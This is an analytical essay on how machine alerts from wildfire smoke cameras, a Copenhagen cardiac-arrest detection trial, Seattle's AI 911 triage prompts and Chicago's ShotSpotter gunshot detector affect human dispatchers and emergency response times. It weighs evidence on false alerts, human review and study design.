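Counts for the same place and season can differ too. In May 2024, The Standard's *How AI technology is being used to prevent forest fires* credited the seven Victorian cameras with detecting 14 unplanned fires in the season just ended. The state's 2026 announcement gave 40 fires for that season, 2023–24. The larger number might include planned burns or fires outside the official season. In New South Wales, the Parkes Champion-Post's *AI-powered drones enhancing response to bushfires* reported that high-definition cameras had detected nearly 4,000 fires in a year,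 about six times Pano AI's summer count. The article covers a longer period and doesn't specify whether the fires were unplanned or which companies' cameras detected them.

### Tasmania's 550 fires

A local company, Indicium Dynamics, supplies Tasmania's cameras. Its chief executive, Rob Vernon, said the cameras detected more than 550 fires in the 2024–25 season and that 123 of those went "directly through to fire management agencies" (Breen, 2026, *Remote Fire Detection Technology Set to Double Across Tasmania*).

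This is one of the few records to separate fires detected from fires passed on. About 78% of the detections did not go straight to an agency, and Vernon's figures don't show why. They may have been mostly planned burns and fires that crews were already fighting, in which case human review spared duty officers more than 400 needless alerts. But some may have been new fires that a reviewer misjudged, which would have delayed the response.

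Sustainable Timber Tasmania, the state forest company, uses a better format in *Tasmanian Integrated Fire Camera Network*. The summary of the 2025–26 season has separate lines for fires detected, fires escalated to agencies and fires that crews attended, but the company had not filled in the numbers as of April 2026.

Even with numbers, those lines would describe only the fires that the system found. A fire service trying to judge its reviewers would also need:

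- the number of alerts the software raised, and how many a person dismissed
- how many of the dismissed alerts were real fires
- how long each alert waited for a decision
- the fires within view that the software never flagged.

The system presumably already stores the time of each alert, and the agency has a list of fires reported by callers, crews and aircraft. Matching the two once a season would repeat FireWatch's search without lighting test fires. Ideally, someone other than the vendor would do the matching, using a rule set in advance for how close an alert must be to a fire, in time and distance, to count as a match.

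Staff can also describe what the figures don't show. The complaint at Colac came from a debriefing at the end of the trial, and Sonoma's account of being overwhelmed came from a county manager. Newspaper interviews are less likely to cover this. In *New Early Detection Cameras in NSW Spotting Fires Before They Spread* (Doak and Holdsworth, 2025), Catherine Clarke, a lookout near Adelong, said her job needs both people and cameras, and that AI hasn't caught up with "the natural eye". The article doesn't mention how many alerts anyone receives. A useful survey would ask dispatchers and duty officers how many alerts they get on a busy day and how many they leave unopened.

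### Beating the first call

Agencies often judge a camera by whether it detects a fire before the first emergency call. An Arizona Public Service meteorologist told the Associated Press that the utility's cameras give notice an average of about 45 minutes before the first 911 call. The Standard reported that cameras in the Green Triangle were up to six minutes ahead of other sources in areas that traditional towers covered poorly.

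An average lead can be misleading because one fire can raise it sharply. If a camera detects nine fires 5 minutes before a caller reports them, and a tenth in a remote area 405 minutes before, its average lead is 45 minutes. It is also unclear how the utility treats fires that nobody called in or that a caller reported first.

An early camera alert helps only if people act on it. If a camera flags smoke ten minutes before a caller does, but a reviewer takes eight minutes to confirm it, the crew gains two minutes. The crew gains no time if the duty officer waits for a call before sending anyone. FWPA's *Scoping an Automated Forest Fire Detection and Suppression Framework* (2025), a report on the Green Triangle, identified a need to detect fires within 5 minutes and have crews working on them within 20 minutes of detection. The second target depends on human review and driving time as well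 as the camera.

The benefit of early detection depends on the fire. Matthews and colleagues used older Australian experiments to estimate that, in dry fuel but fairly mild weather, a new forest fire can grow by up to 0.15 hectares for every ten minutes of delay. By that estimate, detecting the fire 20 minutes earlier would save at most 0.3 hectares. On a day of extreme heat and wind, those 20 minutes could determine whether the first crew can stop the fire.

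Individual successes are hard to interpret for the same reason. On 12 December 2025, a Tasmanian camera detected a fire in dense bush at Golden Valley from 19 kilometres away, and crews had put it out by 11 that morning. Shaun Suitor of Sustainable Timber Tasmania said in The Star's *Smoke alert! Early detection cameras can prevent deadly bushfires in Australia* (2026) that without the camera nobody would have seen the fire for hours and it would have become uncontrollable. He may well be right, since few people live there, but nobody can observe what the fire would have done without the camera.

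Fire size seems a better measure, but cameras can raise the percentage of fires kept small without preventing any large ones. CBS News reported in 2023 that Cal Fire aims to keep 95% of its fires to 10 acres or less. Suppose a district records 100 fires a year and 10 of them exceed 10 acres, so 90% stay small. It then installs cameras, which find another 100 tiny fires that would have gone out unnoticed. It now records 200 fires, 10 of them large, and meets the 95% target. This could easily happen in practice. Suitor said that Tasmania is "seeing a lot more fires" since the cameras arrived, and Cal Fire has put out some that nobody ever reported.

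Counting large fires avoids this problem, but it requires a fair comparison. Agencies tend to put cameras where the risk is highest, and one season can be far worse than the next, so comparing districts with and without cameras, or one year with the year before, could mislead. It would be better to switch on the alerts district by district, in random order, over several seasons. Researchers would then count every fire over 10 acres within the cameras' view, however it was found, and compare districts with and without alerts in the same season.

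Such a study would need about 350 large fires without alerts and 280 with them to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in large fires. These figures assume that fires start independently, but many start on the same few bad days, so the real requirement would be higher. California or several Australian states together might have enough large fires over a few years. Cal Fire's own rollout was too quick, extending the software from its pilot to all 21 dispatch centres within about two months and leaving no centres for comparison.

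Economic studies have to assume how much early detection reduces the size of fires. In *Measuring the economic impact of early bushfire detection*, Biddle, Bryant and colleagues (2020) modelled what Australia might save by 2049 if it invested in early detection, so their estimate depends on the reduction they assumed.

An agency that can't run a large trial could at least measure the steps between an alert and a response. Pano AI's co-founder and chief commercial officer, Arvind Satyam, told Countryman that the system had cut the time firefighters need to call for aerial support from 30 minutes to 5. This is the company's own figure, and the article doesn't explain how it was measured. But the time firefighters take to act is a closer measure of the effect on a fire than the time of the first alert.

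## A randomised trial of AI alerts in an emergency dispatch centre

Copenhagen's ambulance service ran a randomised trial of AI alerts, a kind of comparison still needed for smoke cameras. Software analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood, and dispatchers were shown about half of its alerts, chosen at random. The software found more arrests than the dispatchers did. But when dispatchers could see the alerts, they did not recognise arrests any sooner, and any increase in the number they recognised was small enough to be due to chance.

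A dispatcher who suspects a cardiac arrest can talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) before the ambulance arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which ran for 16 months from September 2018.

### Alerts shown and alerts suppressed

The Copenhagen centre serves 1.8 million people. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training. During each call, the software used the conversation so far to recalculate the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a random number generator assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the other, the system recorded the time of the alert but displayed nothing. Dispatchers could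 ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

The centre received 226,130 calls, but the software processed only 169,049 because the servers were too small. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls that the software had flagged. They then removed repeat calls, requests from the police, cases where somebody had started CPR before calling, and any call without an arrest confirmed by the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry, which left 654 calls.

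| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

Recognition differed by 2.6 percentage points (P = .15), a difference that chance could easily have produced. Judging from the counts, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

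The displayed alerts appeared 83 seconds into the call on average, and dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds later. When the system suppressed the alert, dispatchers recognised the arrest 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every displayed alert, they would have caught the 22 arrests they missed and recognised the other 296 about 20 seconds sooner.

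The table also shows that in the group that saw alerts, dispatchers recognised 90 arrests without then giving CPR instructions, four times the number they failed to recognise. An alert of this kind does little to prevent these cases. In some of them the caller couldn't reach the patient, and in others the caller was a health worker who may not have needed instructions.

### What a dispatcher saw

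Of the processed calls, 1,110 (0.7%) involved a confirmed arrest that had begun before the ambulance crew arrived. The software flagged 85.0% of these arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But the software's positive predictive value, the share of flagged calls that were confirmed arrests, was 17.8%, compared with 55.8% for dispatchers.

Of the 2,581 alerts that dispatchers were due to see, 2,122 (82%) were false. But dispatchers across the whole centre saw only about five alerts a day, or roughly one for every 65 calls the software processed. Sonoma County's dispatchers had 18 on their first day. Alert overload is therefore unlikely to explain the Copenhagen result, although every alert arrived during an emergency call.

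The 17.8% figure also overstates how useful an alert was. An alert that confirmed what the dispatcher already thought could add little. The valuable alerts contradicted the dispatcher, and they were right much less often. Across both groups, dispatchers failed to recognise 54 of the flagged arrests in the analysis. Over the same period, the software produced 1,519 false alerts on calls that had not received the full cardiac arrest response. If those were the calls on which the dispatcher saw no sign of an arrest, about one in 29 contradicting alerts was right.

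A dispatcher who overruled such an alert would nearly always have been correct, but the service might still want dispatchers to act on it. The researchers estimated that full compliance would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. That is 28 extra responses for each additional cardiac arrest recognised. Many ambulance services would probably accept this for a condition that kills within minutes, though it would be harder to accept when few ambulances were free.

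The other 2,764 false alerts seem to have done very little harm, because those calls got the full response anyway. Presumably many of the patients were seriously ill with something else.

### Calls the comparison left out

The researchers included only confirmed arrests, which removed every false alert from the comparison. Their main result therefore can't show whether false alerts did harm, for example by prompting dispatchers to order CPR for someone who didn't need it or to send the physician away from another patient. The randomisation would have allowed a test, because the system had shown 2,122 false alerts and suppressed 2,161. The researchers could have compared how often dispatchers sent a full response in each group, but the paper gives only a combined figure.

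The trial also cannot show whether dispatchers relied too heavily on the software when it missed an arrest. It missed about 167 of the 1,110 arrests, and those calls were not randomised. Dispatchers who had come to rely on the alerts might have become slower to recognise these patients.

However, the trial gave dispatchers little reason to rely on the alerts. The software was down for a quarter of the calls and the system hid about half of the alerts, so a real arrest had a little under a one in three chance of producing a visible alert. When no alert appeared, dispatchers couldn't tell whether the software was down, the alert was hidden, or the software had found nothing. In a service that displayed every alert and had adequate servers, the chance of a visible alert would be about 85%. Complacency would be a more serious worry there, and the Copenhagen result can't rule it out.

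There was also little room for improvement. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 points, based on an earlier study of recorded calls. But dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests without seeing an alert, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. Their rate was higher than the 77.5% for all arrests because the comparison was limited to patients the software had flagged, who were apparently easier to recognise. According to Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the dispatchers and the software missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points, the trial would have needed about 1,700 confirmed arrests in each group.

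Blomberg and colleagues also acknowledge that the same dispatchers handled both groups of calls. A dispatcher who had learned from earlier alerts what a cardiac arrest sounds like could have used that knowledge on a later call with no alert. This would have raised recognition in both groups and made the alerts look less useful than they were. Assigning whole dispatch centres to one condition or the other would avoid this problem but require a much larger trial.

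The trial's main outcome was recognition, which does not ensure survival. The patient's heartbeat returned in 31.8% of cases with alerts and 28.9% without, and this difference too could easily be due to chance.

### Why the alerts changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues concluded from the unchanged recognition rate that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, but their results don't show how many alerts dispatchers accepted. In April 2025 Hildt wrote that no empirical study had investigated the reasons. She thought distrust and poor training were plausible, and added that the software didn't explain its alerts and that many of them were false. The alerts were also often redundant, which may explain some of the result without any psychological cause.

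In most calls, the alert was redundant. Like the air traffic controllers, the dispatcher was already looking into the problem, and usually reached the right answer within seconds of the alert. But dispatchers still missed 22 arrests with an alert on the screen. Without alerts, they would have been expected to miss about 30 of the 318. The alerts therefore helped dispatchers recognise at most about eight of those 30 arrests, and even that difference may be due to chance.

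Distrust is a reasonable explanation for the 22. Dispatchers had seen that most alerts were false, and those that contradicted their own judgement were nearly always false. But the students in the chemical plant experiments kept checking unreliable alarms until they became too busy, and a dispatcher can also check, by asking the caller again whether the patient is breathing. The Copenhagen protocol instead told dispatchers who heeded an alert to send the full response immediately, so accepting a doubtful alert meant committing those resources to what might be a false alarm.

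The researchers said they should have given dispatchers more education about the software. Training could plausibly have helped if dispatchers didn't know the service was willing to send many unnecessary ambulances to find one more cardiac arrest. Training that covered only how accurate the alerts were might have confirmed their doubts.

The effect of not giving dispatchers reasons for the alerts is harder to assess. Hildt cites an analysis by Julia Amann and colleagues suggesting that explanations could increase trust and compliance. If the screen had shown the caller's words that triggered the alert, a dispatcher could have asked another question about them. The dispatcher might also have rejected the alert more quickly, for instance if the software had misheard the caller. Greater compliance would be a poor measure of success here, since it includes compliance with false alerts.

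Another trial could separate these explanations by training a random half of the dispatchers and adding reasons to a random half of the alerts. If the reasons helped trained and untrained dispatchers equally, lack of training would be a weaker explanation. To measure how often alerts were redundant, researchers could ask dispatchers to record their own suspicions before any alert appeared, although this extra step might slow urgent calls.

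### Seattle's prompts to send fewer ambulances

The Copenhagen researchers had studied a system from the Danish company Corti, whose software Seattle uses for nearly the opposite purpose. According to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), the software has analysed all of the Seattle Fire Department's 911 medical calls since December 2023 and suggested which patients the dispatcher should transfer to a nurse line in Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send a car to take the patient to a clinic, or order an ambulance.

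The department had already signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019, around the time the company was testing its cardiac arrest detection on Seattle calls. At first, the department used the AI only to check the quality of completed calls. Its medical director, Michael Sayre, also co-authored the Copenhagen trial.

A dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt in Seattle may delay an ambulance that the patient needs, whereas following a wrong alert in Copenhagen meant sending an unnecessary one. Ignoring a wrong prompt does no harm. The main danger is therefore automation bias, which a department could make worse by pushing hard for compliance. Assistant chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that dispatchers who ignore the prompts face no penalty.

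Seattle's dispatchers seem to have responded to the prompts. In a 2024 news release, Corti quoted Sayre crediting the technology with a 50% rise in calls sent to the nurse line. The fire department later corrected the figure to 32%, and Corti said the increase was in line with the department's protocols. There was no comparison group of calls without prompts, so changes in staffing, demand or policy could account for some of the increase. Sayre had also hoped that dispatchers would use the nurse line more consistently, but he reported in 2025 that they had not. Perhaps dispatchers who already transferred many calls welcomed the prompts while others kept ignoring them.

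A 32% increase could mean that more people with minor problems got suitable help, or that more people who needed an ambulance waited for one. The city can't easily tell which, because in 2022 it exempted ambulances ordered through the nurse line from its response time standards and stopped tracking them. That year, before the live prompts began, 71-year-old Pamela Hogan waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance after a transfer. Her estate sued, alleging that she died without receiving care, and the ambulance contractor settled in 2026.

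City council members questioned the department about the arrangement in September 2026. Fire chief Harold Scoggins replied that a message can appear on the screen based on the caller's words, pace and tone, but the decision "still rests with the dispatcher" (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed this as keeping humans in the loop. Officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program but gave no details. In May the department had no figures to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers.

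The department could adapt the Copenhagen design fairly cheaply by suppressing a random half of the prompts. It would count how many patients in each group went to the nurse line and how many of those needed an ambulance, and measure how long the ambulance took to reach them. The analysis should include the wrong prompts, which the Copenhagen analysis left out.

### The 2019 memo

In November 2026, The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a Seattle Times investigation, disclosed that a city technology officer had warned the fire department about the project in 2019. She knew of research showing that AI could perpetuate or worsen bias, and she worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but apparently little was done about them.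 According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), her memo mentioned bias by accent, disability and race. Experts now want the department to suspend the live prompts until it has completed a public evaluation.

The concern about accents has some support from Copenhagen, where Hildt notes that the system had limitations with callers who had dialects or accents or did not speak Danish. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter co-written by the computational linguist Emily Bender, makes the general point that automatic speech processing does not work equally well for everyone. A caller whom the software misunderstood in Copenhagen could still rely on the dispatcher's unaided judgment, whereas in Seattle the same misunderstanding could make a serious illness look minor and produce a prompt to divert the call. Neither source shows that this has happened in Seattle.

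City officials responded to the memo story by saying that human dispatchers still make the final decisions and are trained to be fair, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary prepared with AI tools. The summary doesn't say whether the officials spoke for the fire department, but their response matches what Lombard and Scoggins had said earlier in the year. However, a fair-minded dispatcher can correct a biased prompt only by noticing that it is wrong, which may be hardest with callers whom the software also understands poorly. Because single calls wouldn't reveal a pattern, finding one would require comparing prompt rates among patients with similar medical needs but different accents or languages.

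The Seattle Fire Department has been more open about a newer Corti product, which transcribes conversations between crews and patients. Its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a pilot of at least six months, in which crews tell patients about the transcription and turn it off if a patient objects. When Beekman reported on the live prompts in June, 911 callers had no such notice or choice.

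Sayre has said the next step is to use the prompts on calls about more serious conditions. That would presumably count as a new use under the city's current AI policy, which, The Urbanist reports, requires employees to complete a racial equity assessment before using AI in a new way. According to NewsBreak, the mayor's office has promised a public update on all of the city's AI uses in early 2027, but the university has not given a date for its results.

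## What happened when crews were sent to machine alerts

Once an alert passes human review, responding to it takes up a crew's time. Copenhagen's dispatchers could ignore an alert, but Chicago's police routinely sent officers to confirmed alerts from a gunshot detector for more than seven years. According to the most careful study of the results, people who called 911 about other urgent matters waited nearly two minutes longer for an officer.

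### From microphone to patrol car

The detector, ShotSpotter, uses microphones on buildings and streetlights. Its maker, now called SoundThinking, has its own staff review the alerts, much as Pano AI does. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the city's Office of Inspector General, describes the process. An algorithm flags sounds that resemble gunshots and calculates where they came from, using the times and angles at which they reached several microphones. An employee whom the company calls an acoustic expert then listens to the recording and decides whether it was gunfire. This reviewer is supposed to filter out fireworks, a common source of false alarms.

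A confirmed alert appeared in the city's emergency communications office, on officers' phones and in a police support centre for the district. An analyst at the support centre reported it to the communications office, where a dispatcher sent officers. The alert had the same priority as a 911 call about an imminent threat to life. Officers had to search within 25 metres of the reported spot for victims, witnesses and evidence such as shell casings.

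Chicago introduced the system in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, starting where gun violence was worst. Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, report about 70 dispatches a day, which doubled the number of gunfire reports that needed a rapid response. About three officers usually went to each scene, and they spent an average of 20 minutes there. That comes to roughly 75 officer-hours a day, compared with 23 if only one officer had gone each time.

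The daily number of alerts seems to have grown. The inspector general counted 50,176 dispatched alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, or 97 a day. South Side Weekly, a Chicago newspaper, reported 43,503 alerts in 2023, or 119 a day.

### Longer waits for other calls

Topper and Ferrazares used a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of the alerts on Chicago's response times from the effects of the pandemic and a rise in violence, which also changed police work in those years. Suppose the average wait for an officer rises from 12 minutes to 15 in a district that gets the microphones, and from 12 to 13 in a district that doesn't. The researchers would attribute two of the three extra minutes to the microphones and the third to citywide changes. Because the districts got the system at different times, the researchers could also use those still waiting for it as a comparison.

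They examined 911 calls from 2016 to 2022 in the category that covers threats to life, injury and major property damage. Before adjusting for anything else, officers typically took about 13 minutes to arrive, of which about 5 passed before a dispatcher found someone to send. With ShotSpotter, finding an officer took about a minute longer and arrival was nearly two minutes later. The delays were larger on days when a district had fewer officers on duty than usual:

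| Effect of ShotSpotter on urgent 911 calls | Time to find an officer | Time until an officer arrived |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +23% | +13% |
| Days with more officers than the median | +14% | +8% |
| Days with fewer officers than the median | +27% | +17% |

The effect on arrival times also varied by time of day. It was close to zero between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when ShotSpotter alerts were least common, and nearly three minutes between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. Both patterns are what we would expect if the alerts were using up officers' time, because extra work in any queue causes the longest delays when there is little spare capacity.

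The method assumes common trends, meaning that without ShotSpotter, response times in the 12 districts would have risen and fallen in step with those in the other ten. No one can test this directly, but Topper and Ferrazares found little sign of separate trends in the year before each district got the system. They also got similar results when they allowed for the opening of the support centres and the introduction of body cameras, which happened at around the same time.

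The alerts may not have caused all of the delay. The city chose the first districts for ShotSpotter because they were violent, and the delays took several months to appear. Violence rose in 2020, and if it strained police more in the ShotSpotter districts than elsewhere, the researchers would have wrongly attributed some of the delay to the alerts. When they left out the ten districts that never got ShotSpotter, they still estimated longer waits, but the results were no longer consistent with their main findings. They attributed this to losing about half their data, which is reasonable, but it means the findings rely heavily on comparing violent districts with calmer ones.

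Arrival times were also missing for about 45% of the calls, probably because officers didn't report reaching the scene. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) found that police recorded an arrival time for 49% of dispatched calls in 2022 and only 60% in 2025. The records of when a dispatcher assigned an officer had no such gaps, so the one-minute delay in finding an officer is the more reliable of the two results.

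Because of the delays, the chance that an urgent call led to an arrest fell by 9%. About 3% of these calls had led to an arrest before, so this is roughly one fewer arrest for every 370 calls. An earlier draft, *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023), reported a 14% fall for domestic battery. Officers also reached medical emergencies 69 seconds later. Chicago's ambulance crews wait for police before approaching a scene that might be dangerous, so some patients may also have waited longer for treatment.

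Topper and Ferrazares found no reduction in gun violence that might have justified the delays. Gun arrests, solved gun crimes and the number of gun victims did not change significantly. In a revised version of the study, published online by the *Journal of Human Resources* in July 2026, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) report almost the same delays for calls unrelated to gunfire. It took 22% longer to dispatch an officer and 13% longer for one to arrive.

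### What officers found

In the inspector general's data, 4,556 of the 50,176 dispatched alerts, or 9.1%, led to a report of a crime that probably involved a gun. Police may find no evidence of real gunfire, so this figure can't show that most of the alerts were false, though people have often cited it as evidence of that. A person can fire into the air and leave before police come. Casings can be hard to find in the dark, the shooter may pick them up, and a revolver doesn't eject any. Witnesses may not want to talk.

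Police recorded no outcome for 16.6% of the alerts, and excluding those raises the share to 10.9%. The communications office had also marked more than 8,000 ShotSpotter events as duplicates, but the inspector general kept most of them in the count. If several alerts came from one shooting and police filed the crime under only one of them, the others would seem to have led to nothing.

A similar study by the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights organisation, found that about 86% of alerts led to no crime report. The consultancy Edgeworth Economics raised a related objection in its *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*. It argued that the city's dispatch data don't capture police work done after the first response, so a missing report can't be used to judge accuracy. That goes a little too far, because if nearly all the alerts were real gunfire,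 one would expect officers to find some trace of it more often than one time in ten, even allowing for darkness and reluctant witnesses.

The 9.1% could also overstate how many alerts were really gunfire, because it would include cases where officers stopped someone near the scene and found an illegal gun, even though nobody may have fired it. SoundThinking puts its accuracy across all customers at 97%. The true share for Chicago is probably between the two figures, but that range is too wide to be very useful.

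An officer searching for casings is unavailable to someone waiting for police after a burglary, whether the noise was a pistol or a firework. A real shooting would usually keep the officer busy for longer. Before ShotSpotter, officers spent an average of 65 minutes on 911 calls about guns, more than three times as long as on a typical ShotSpotter alert.

Sending officers also harmed some of the people they met. The inspector general linked 1,056 of the alerts to at least one police stop, involving 1,740 people in all, and found evidence that frequent alerts in an area had changed how some officers treated people there. According to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026), the city agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a suit alleging that police used alerts as a pretext for searches, and $500,000 to a man charged with murder on the basis of an alert.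 In March 2021 an officer responding to an alert shot and killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo.

### Why review did not limit the load

A company reviewer had approved every alert in the inspector general's count, and an analyst and a dispatcher had then handled it. Even with this human review, the city had about 100 dispatches a day.

The company's reviewers may well have stopped many false alarms. The inspector general counted only the alerts that got through, so its figures don't measure how many more police would have received without the reviewers. But the reviewers, like Alchera's employee in Sonoma County, had a narrow task. They decided whether a noise was gunfire. They couldn't tell from the audio whether anyone was still at the scene or whether officers would find anything, and they didn't know how many patrol cars were free.

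ShotSpotter's contract may also have made reviewers more willing to pass doubtful sounds to police. According to South Side Weekly, it required the company to detect at least 90% of outdoor gunfire from guns without silencers. Dismissing a real gunshot could therefore count against the company, while a false alert took up the time of the city's officers. Signal detection theory predicts that reviewers in this position would accept weaker evidence of gunfire, but no direct evidence shows that the contract affected their decisions.

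The people checking the sound lacked the information to weigh one emergency against another. The dispatcher knew how busy the police were, but had little freedom to use that knowledge because a police order called for immediate dispatch. Giving a lower priority to alerts without a matching 911 call would have reduced the load, but the city had bought the system to get those alerts.

### After the city switched it off

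Mayor Brandon Johnson ended the contract in September 2024. If the alerts had been delaying responses to other calls, response times should then have improved more in the neighbourhoods that lost the microphones than in the rest of the city.

*Chicago After Shotspotter*, a May 2026 report from the UChicago Justice Project, which the sociologist Robert Vargas leads, compared response times across police beats, the small areas that patrol cars cover. In beats that had ShotSpotter, officers reached urgent calls not involving gunshots 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the system was shut down than in the six months before. Response times in other beats improved by about half as much.

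SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, responded in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. He pointed out that about 2 minutes of the 4.2-minute improvement also occurred in beats without the system, so at most 2.2 minutes could be due to the shutdown. The months before the shutdown were mostly summer and the months after it mostly winter, when there is less crime. The gap between the two kinds of beat also hardly changed in September and became large only in December. If officers had gained 75 hours a day as soon as the alerts stopped, other callers might have benefited sooner.

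He attributed the change to a yearly seasonal pattern, but gave figures for only one year, when the season changed at the same time as the shutdown. The project's other comparison accounts for the seasons better, because it compares the first nine months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. It found an improvement of 2.36 minutes in the former ShotSpotter beats and 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference of 1.26 minutes is much smaller than the headline figure, but close in size to the change Topper and Ferrazares found in the opposite direction.

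Clark's complaint that the project left out gunshot calls is weaker. Vargas said that police data did not always separate those calls from ShotSpotter alerts. The question was also whether people with other emergencies waited less, so their calls are the right ones to count. The project did not measure whether shooting victims waited longer, which would require gunshot calls.

Violent crime fell by 11% and homicide by 32% in the former ShotSpotter beats between the same two periods. This is a more serious difficulty, because less crime would also free officers, with or without the alerts. Police also recorded arrival times more often in 2025 than in 2024, so some of the apparent improvement could come from a change in which calls have a recorded time.

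Vargas told a city council committee that his comparison was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026), and said he would release a causal analysis in August. The comparison modestly supports the earlier study but isn't enough evidence on its own. Even one of its critics, VerBruggen, accepted that police who respond to more gunshot alerts have less time for other work, calling this "a fair issue to raise", according to The College Fix's *UChicago study on faults of gunshot detection tool faces criticism*.

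### Faster to the gunshots?

Reaching shooting victims sooner might have justified the extra wait for some callers, but the evidence that alerts achieved this depends a great deal on how arrival was measured. Chicago's police department reported that between 2018 and early 2024 officers reached ShotSpotter alerts more than two minutes faster on average than 911 calls about gunfire, based on times that officers logged themselves. Researchers at Northeastern University used the GPS positions of patrol cars instead. They found that officers responding to alerts arrived about ten seconds faster for non-fatal shootings and reports of shots, but about three seconds slower for fatal shootings. Eric Piza, one of the researchers, told South Side Weekly that officers elsewhere had admitted marking themselves as arrived before they got there, so that they could give an active shooting their full attention.

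The GPS figures look more trustworthy, but they may understate the benefit. A measurement that starts when the police are notified leaves out the time gained when an alert arrives before the first phone call. In Kansas City, alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call, according to SoundThinking's summary of Piza's work. The Chicago data also showed that officers stopped closer to the gunfire when they had an alert, which could help them find a victim on a dark street.

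Police also responded faster in Durham, North Carolina, where the median response time fell by 1.2 minutes during a one-year pilot, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*. But the pilot covered only three square miles, while Chicago's system covered about 100, so the Durham result may not show what happens when alerts take up much of a force's time.

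Gunshot detectors can also miss many shootings. In Durham's pilot area, ShotSpotter produced alerts for 26 of 52 serious incidents, while people called 911 about 50. In Chicago, the police department's report listed 205 shootings that the sensors missed in 2023. South Side Weekly found 575 emails in which police told the company about gunfire that the system had missed or put in the wrong place. Even those emails cover only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

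These misses would matter more if residents stopped calling. The inspector general cites a study in St. Louis in which 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the city installed ShotSpotter. Residents may have relied on the system to alert police, although the drop could have other causes. Total police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80%, and the researchers found no significant reduction in crime attributable to the system.

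### Victims nobody had called about

The best argument for ShotSpotter is that it can direct responders to people who are shot when nobody calls 911. SoundThinking says that only about 12% of gunfire leads to a call. That estimate comes from research in Washington, DC, and Oakland that used ShotSpotter's own detections as its count of gunfire. If some of those detections were fireworks, people report a larger share of gunfire than the estimate suggests, though plenty clearly still goes unreported.

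Chicago police said that between 2021 and 2024 they gave aid to 103 gunshot victims after an alert with no 911 call. If the count stops in April 2024, like the rest of the department's data, that is about 31 people a year. At the 2023 rate of alerts, there was one such victim for every 1,400 alerts, or roughly 1,600 officer-hours per victim. A city could reasonably decide that this was worth it, but it would also have to count the callers who waited longer for help because officers were responding to alerts, and they are much harder to identify.

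A 2024 analysis by the University of Chicago Crime Lab is the basis for much larger claims. The Crime Lab, which is separate from Vargas's group, published the analysis as a newspaper opinion article, along with its computer code. The researchers compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without ShotSpotter, assuming that streets on opposite sides of a boundary are otherwise much alike. According to a Star Tribune editorial, they found that the fatality rate was about 4 percentage points lower where the system operated, compared with an overall rate of 17%. For the 2,124 shootings in the ShotSpotter districts in 2023, that would mean about 85 lives saved. SoundThinking says the researchers estimated the chance of a benefit this large at about three in four.

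The alerts may have saved some lives, but 85 a year seems too many given the other figures. Over the same period of just over three years, police reported helping 452 gunshot victims when there was an alert, with or without a call, or about 136 a year. For the estimate to be right, the alerts would have to have saved well over half of them. WTTW News also reports that ShotSpotter never sent paramedics directly, though officers at the scene could presumably call for them.

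People who want the system back cite cases since the shutdown. Peter Chico, an alderman and former police officer, described one in Fox 32 Chicago's *Nearly a year later, Chicago still hasn't chosen a ShotSpotter successor*. A neighbour heard shots between 2:00 and 2:30 a.m. but didn't call the police. The next day, shortly before noon, someone found a body near a parked car. If the microphones had picked up the shots, an alert would probably have brought officers during the night. It's unclear from his account whether the victim would have survived.

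In November 2026, more than 72% of Chicago voters supported a return to gunshot detection in a non-binding referendum, and the council voted 43–7 to press for a contract, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. Mayor Johnson wants a pilot first. The city has asked bidders for a system that reports incidents within 60 seconds and with 95% accuracy. Neither requirement limits how many alerts the police would have to answer, so a more sensitive system could meet both and still take more officers away from other calls.

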